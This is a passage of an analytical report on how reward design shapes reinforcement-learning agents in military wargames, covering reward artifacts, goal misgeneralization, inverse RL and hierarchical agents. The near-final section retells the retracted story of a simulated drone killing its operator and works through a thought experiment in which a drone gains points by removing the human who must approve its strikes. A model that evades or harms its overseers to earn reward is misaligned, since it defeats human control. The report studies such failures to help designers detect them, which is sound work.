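Black and Darken blame the decline on the growing number of possible situations, given a fixed budget of 10 million training steps. That is plausible, but the discount factor of 0.93 may also have contributed. Units move one at a time, so if each move counts as a step, a turn contains more steps when there are more units. With four units on a 5-by-5 board, a reward four turns away would keep 31 per cent of its value. With eight units on a 10-by-10 board, a reward nine turns away would keep about half of one per cent, and the agent would have had almost no reason to head for a distant city. Retraining it on the large board with a higher discount factor would show how much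 of the decline is due to discounting.

### Training several agents

If three in ten training runs end in a useless policy, a study with one run has a 70 per cent chance of missing the problem. The chance falls to 17 per cent with five runs and about 3 per cent with ten. Many defence studies trained one agent per reward, so a reader cannot tell whether a poor result came from the reward or from an unlucky training run.

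When agents learn different policies, at least some of them have usually failed to find the best one, unless several policies earn the same reward. Agreement is less informative, since every agent may have missed the same opportunity. In the marine battles, sensors alerted Red when Blue units entered certain areas, and Blue units that avoided the sensors stayed invisible. None of the ten unguided agents learned to exploit this.

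### Changing the opponent and the map

Basak and colleagues traced the success of the best unguided agent in those battles to Red's script, although the agent's behaviour looked like a feigned retreat. Red kept a queue of the Blue units that had set off a sensor and attacked them in order. Blue's marines advanced until they set off a sensor, then turned back and split up. The first units in the queue moved to the rear, and Red chased them under concentrated fire from the others.

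Only one of the ten agents learned to retreat. The researchers suggested testing it against a Red force that picks its targets at random or starts with the latest arrival, but did not report doing so. Such a test would show whether the retreat is a tactic that still wins against these opponents or only exploits the order in which the original Red force picks its targets.

Black and Darken trained and tested their agents against the same scripted opponent. They ran 100,000 battles for each agent and board, which makes the averages very precise, but only for that opponent. Testing against a different script, or against a human player for a few dozen battles, would have been more informative than the last 90,000 battles.

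Results can also depend heavily on the starting position. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) report preliminary agents that trained on a single starting position on a 10-by-10 board and averaged 1,071 and 1,096, compared with 814 for the script. With random starting positions, the later agent in the table lost badly to the script on a board of the same size. The later battles also had more units, so the starting positions account for an unknown part of the change.

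### Watching replays

Replays can help analysts choose which rivals to compute and which opponents to try. Chance, Pender and colleagues relied on replays in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* to interpret Red Force Response, a tool built by the company Frazer-Nash for a project of the British defence laboratory Dstl. The tool trains a Red force against a Blue plan to show Blue's planners how an enemy might defeat the plan.

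In one scenario, Red must destroy Blue's armour before it captures two bridges. A Red unit earns 1 point for each Blue unit it destroys. When all the armour is gone, each surviving Red unit earns another point. Each unit also loses a small amount, called a "living cost", as time passes. The trained agent won 91 per cent of its test campaigns, compared with 27 per cent for a human-written plan.

Heat maps and playback showed Red concentrating its aircraft and waiting at the edge of Blue's missile range until all its air-defence suppression aircraft could engage at once. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that a real commander might not accept the risks the agent took, but argue that Blue should still prepare for them.

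The reward makes such risks likely. At a 91 per cent chance of victory, the survival bonus is worth 0.91 points before discounting. A Red aircraft that dies while destroying one Blue unit, whether a fighter or a single armoured unit, earns 1 point and gives up 0.91, so the trade is worthwhile unless the aircraft could have expected more kills later. If Red is going to lose the campaign, survival earns no bonus.

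The heat map also showed Red's fighters gathering in the southwest, where they shot down Blue aircraft on their way to attack a satellite ground station. Chance and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to protect the station, because Red wins more often when it receives the satellite's reports. But the fighters also earned a point for each Blue aircraft they destroyed, so they may have gone there to find targets. Training the agent without the satellite's reports would separate these explanations, because if the fighters still gathered in the southwest, the reports could not be the reason.

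### What choices reveal about values

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Applied to combat, this means working backwards from the loss exchange rates an agent accepts or refuses to the weight it places on its own losses. Suppose an Atlatl agent makes the joint attacks on one and two Red units but refuses to attack with a single unit. Its choices are consistent with a weight on own losses between 0.25 and 1.45. Offering it a battle in which both sides would lose 200 points would show whether the weight is above or below 1.

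Such a range is a useful description that a commander can compare with his own judgement, but it need not match anything in the reward. Cannon and Goericke's agents learned joint attacks from a reward with no explicit penalty for losses. The marines that Basak and colleagues trained suffered fewer casualties than a force that followed a fixed doctrinal plan, although their reward ignored casualties. An agent rewarded only for kills still needs a living force to make them, so it can appear to value its soldiers' lives. An observer who believed this would be surprised if the agent stopped protecting them once the last enemy was within reach.

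Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described exactly which rewards fit a given policy. List the reward of every state in a column R. Let P* hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy, and let Pₐ hold the same probabilities when it takes some other action *a*. The policy is optimal if, for every such action,

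(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP*)⁻¹R gives the return from each state under the policy. The condition requires that the policy's action leads, on average, to states with returns at least as high as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, so even someone who knew the agent's behaviour perfectly could not rule out that the agent was indifferent to everything. Multiplying a suitable reward by a positive number, or adding a potential-based term to it, gives other rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

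Later work has partly solved this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that small errors in such an assumption can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. An agent stuck in a local optimum violates the assumption badly. The three idle marine forces would appear to be avoiding combat because their reward discouraged it, although they had only failed to learn to fight.

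An agent may also pursue something that only happened to accompany the reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests and trained in levels with few keys. In levels with plenty of keys, they collected far more keys than they could use.

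The first Atlatl city experiment has the same weakness. The city was always in the same hexagon, and the network had no input that marked it. The agents may therefore have learned to go to that hexagon, and would probably have gone there even if the city had been elsewhere. Tests on the original map could not have revealed this, because reaching the hexagon and reaching the city earned the same reward there. The later experiment with five city positions was a better test of whether agents respond to the city itself.

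Varying the training maps helps if the variation separates the intended goal from the features that usually accompany it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) concentrated training on the levels where an agent fell furthest short of the best possible result. In simple grid worlds, this made agents more likely to pursue the intended goal than training on randomly drawn levels did, though it did not always succeed. For a combat agent, the equivalent would be to spend more training on the few maps where the shortest route and the objective lead in different directions.

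### Doctrine and novelty as guides

Doctrine can help an agent escape a local optimum without changing its reward. Basak and colleagues based their guidance on the envelopment, in which one force holds the enemy's attention while another strikes from the side or rear. In the simplest version, Blue's marines started in two separate groups. In another, a script also marched both groups into position before the learning algorithm took over. Each version used ten agents and a million training steps.

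| Guidance | Red's response to a sensor | Average win rate | Average own losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pursues the group that set it off | 70% | 2.4 |
| Two starting positions | pursues the group that set it off | 91% | 2.1 |
| Two starting positions and a scripted approach | pursues the group that set it off | 93% | 2.8 |
| Two starting positions | pursues both groups | 100% | 1.8 |

In the last version, all ten agents learned to lure Red past a hill with one group and ambush it with the other. Seven of the ten learned the same tactic when they had two starting positions and Red pursued only one group. No unguided agent learned it, so the starting positions influenced which tactic the agents found. A victory was worth 280 points with or without an ambush, so the reward did not favour ambushes.

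The evidence that doctrine made learning more reliable is weaker. The version with no failures also changed Red's behaviour, which may explain the result. Even without that change, if three of the 20 agents were bound to fail regardless of guidance, all three would fall in the unguided group about one time in ten. The researchers also divided the force themselves, so the agents did not discover the most doctrinal part of the manoeuvre.

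*Doctrine Informed Maneuver in a Large Starcraft2 Environment*, a follow-up by Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues, compared fixed rules for choosing targets. It used the much larger TigerClaw map, with 16 units on each side. The best rule sent Blue's helicopters against Red's helicopters and then Red's artillery, while Blue's ground units attacked everything else. This rule did much better than attacking whatever was nearest.

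None of the agents in this comparison were trained, and the researchers left combining these rules with learning to future work. They also wrote that learning algorithms fail to find any useful strategy in an environment of this size. This claim is hard to reconcile with the same laboratory's earlier TigerClaw agent, which scored slightly higher than a human player on the agent's own reward, although the forces were different and the learning algorithm may have been too.

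Red Force Response guides exploration with a reward for novelty, usually called curiosity. A second network predicts what the simulation will look like after each action, and the agent earns more the more wrong the prediction is. As the second network learns, the agent earns less for familiar situations. Chance and colleagues tested this in a coastal battle, where Red had to defend a territory with aircraft, a frigate and artillery against a Blue force that followed a fixed plan.

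One study trained an agent on the ordinary reward, another on curiosity alone and a third on both. The combined agent won 85 per cent of 500 test battles, 18 per cent more than the agent with the ordinary reward and 14 per cent more than the curious one. Since there was only one agent of each kind, the combined agent's lead could be due to a lucky training run. More surprisingly, the curious agent, which had no reward for winning, did at least as well as the one trained to win.

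The ordinary reward may explain this. Each unit earned 0.5 points for a move and 5 for an attack, whether or not the attack hit anything. Victory earned 100 points plus one for each step remaining of the 10,800. As long as a unit had ammunition and a target, prolonging the battle by a step therefore lost one point but earned 5 for another attack, a net gain of 4. The average ordinary reward also stayed roughly constant during training, which suggests that it gave the agent little to learn from.

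Rewarding curiosity can draw units to unexplored parts of the map that have nothing to do with the battle. Chance and colleagues subtracted 10 points from units that strayed too far, a penalty meant mainly for aircraft. They also cancelled all reward for any step in which a unit tried to enter impassable terrain, so that the curiosity reward would not draw ships to the coast.

### Dividing the task into levels

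Black's dissertation tried to make large battles manageable by giving each level of command a simpler task. On a 20-by-20 board, a commander agent assigned an area of 10 by 10 hexagons to its managers. A manager chose a 5-by-5 area within it for up to three units, and an operator agent moved each unit. Different levels could have different rewards. At every level, Black provided both scripts and learned policies, and a network that estimated which of them would lead to the highest game score.

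In *Scaling Intelligent Agents*, Black and Darken report that an earlier version of the mixture scored 62.6 per cent better than the best single policy, and that adding policies helped even when they were poor on their own. But the complete hierarchy lost heavily to an enemy using the ordinary script. Black also tested simpler combinations, again with 10,000 battles each.

| Commander | Managers | Operators | Average score |
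|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | ordinary script | 94 |
| city script | city script | city script | −9 |
| balanced script | balanced script | ordinary script | −152 |
| balanced script | mixture | ordinary script | −278 |
| balanced script | balanced script | mixture | −921 |
| mixture | mixture | mixture | −949 |

Replacing one part of a hierarchy at a time helps show which part is causing a problem, just as changing one weight at a time does for a reward. Putting the mixture in charge of the individual units lowered the score by 769 points, compared with 126 when it was in charge of the managers, so most of the loss came from the lowest level. Part of the loss had nothing to do with rewards, because a hierarchy made entirely of scripts also did worse than the ordinary script alone. An operator has no information from outside its small area, which may explain some of that loss.

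The city scripts did best among the hierarchies because the score favours holding cities. A side keeps earning points for a city after its units leave, until an enemy unit enters. Holding every city for all 80 phases of the battle is worth 1,920 points, as much as destroying 19 full-strength units. Black concludes that the score must reflect the behaviour the designer wants. He also suggests that errors at different levels may have compounded one another.

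### Agents with adjustable priorities

Källström and Heintz also tested the adjustable priorities that they recommend for training opponents. In *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they gave the agent its priorities as an input and varied them during training. They reported that a single agent trained this way could approximate the policies of several kinds of agent.

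An agent trained on many combinations of reward weights would let a designer raise the penalty for losses step by step and see where the behaviour changes, without retraining. If the agent kept attacking long after the penalty outweighed the expected gain, its behaviour would be suspect. But the agent may respond poorly to combinations it seldom met in training, so a few separately trained agents are still needed for comparison. A weighted sum also cannot express every order. For example, no weight on losses is equivalent to an order to keep at least six vehicles, because a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh the loss of another vehicle.

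### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a military reward going wrong comes from a talk, not an experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval. When the operator withheld approval, the drone killed the operator. After training that penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower instead.

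The story spread around the world within days. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one. No paper, reward function or recording supports the original version, so it does not belong in a list of observed artifacts.

In a thought experiment, a drone earns 10 points for each of five missile sites it destroys, and its operator forbids attacks on two of them. Obeying earns 30 points. If the drone may attack any site the operator hasn't forbidden, removing him before he can object raises the total to 50. If each strike requires his explicit approval, removing him before he gives it earns nothing. With only a penalty for killing the operator, the drone could still gain by silencing him in other ways, but requiring approval would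 eliminate that gain too. The drone could learn to attack its operator only if the simulation also let it target its own side and it happened to try this during training.

To document an artifact of the reward, a study has to at least describe the simulation, state the reward and record how the trained agents behaved. The Atlatl results meet that standard, but Heron's head-on gun attacks do not, because the published accounts don't state the reward.

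### The failures that nobody publishes

Few defence papers describe a reward that failed. A master's thesis, a doctoral dissertation and progress reports by summer interns are among the frankest accounts, because their writers had room to describe what went wrong. Black and Darken's two conference papers present a method that worked and a plan that looked promising, while the dissertation reports that the complete hierarchy was defeated. Basak and colleagues complain that most research ignores which behaviour an agent has settled on, as long as its reward is high. If so, researchers may not know that their own reward failed.

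Selective publication can greatly distort a catalogue of the behaviour that rewards produce. Suppose that half of all rewards produce odd behaviour, and that researchers publish nine in ten of the sensible results but only one in ten of the odd ones. Odd behaviour would then appear in 10 per cent of published results. Correcting for this requires knowing how many rewards each team tried, which researchers rarely report.

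The known cases are also a biased sample of the failures. Many come from Atlatl because its rules are simple enough for a reader to calculate the best plan and its users published their formulas. In a large simulation with secret weapon data, an agent that is slightly too willing to lose aircraft would be much harder to notice than one that stands still. Designers can use the published cases as a list of faults to look for, but a fault's absence from the list is not evidence that the fault is rare.
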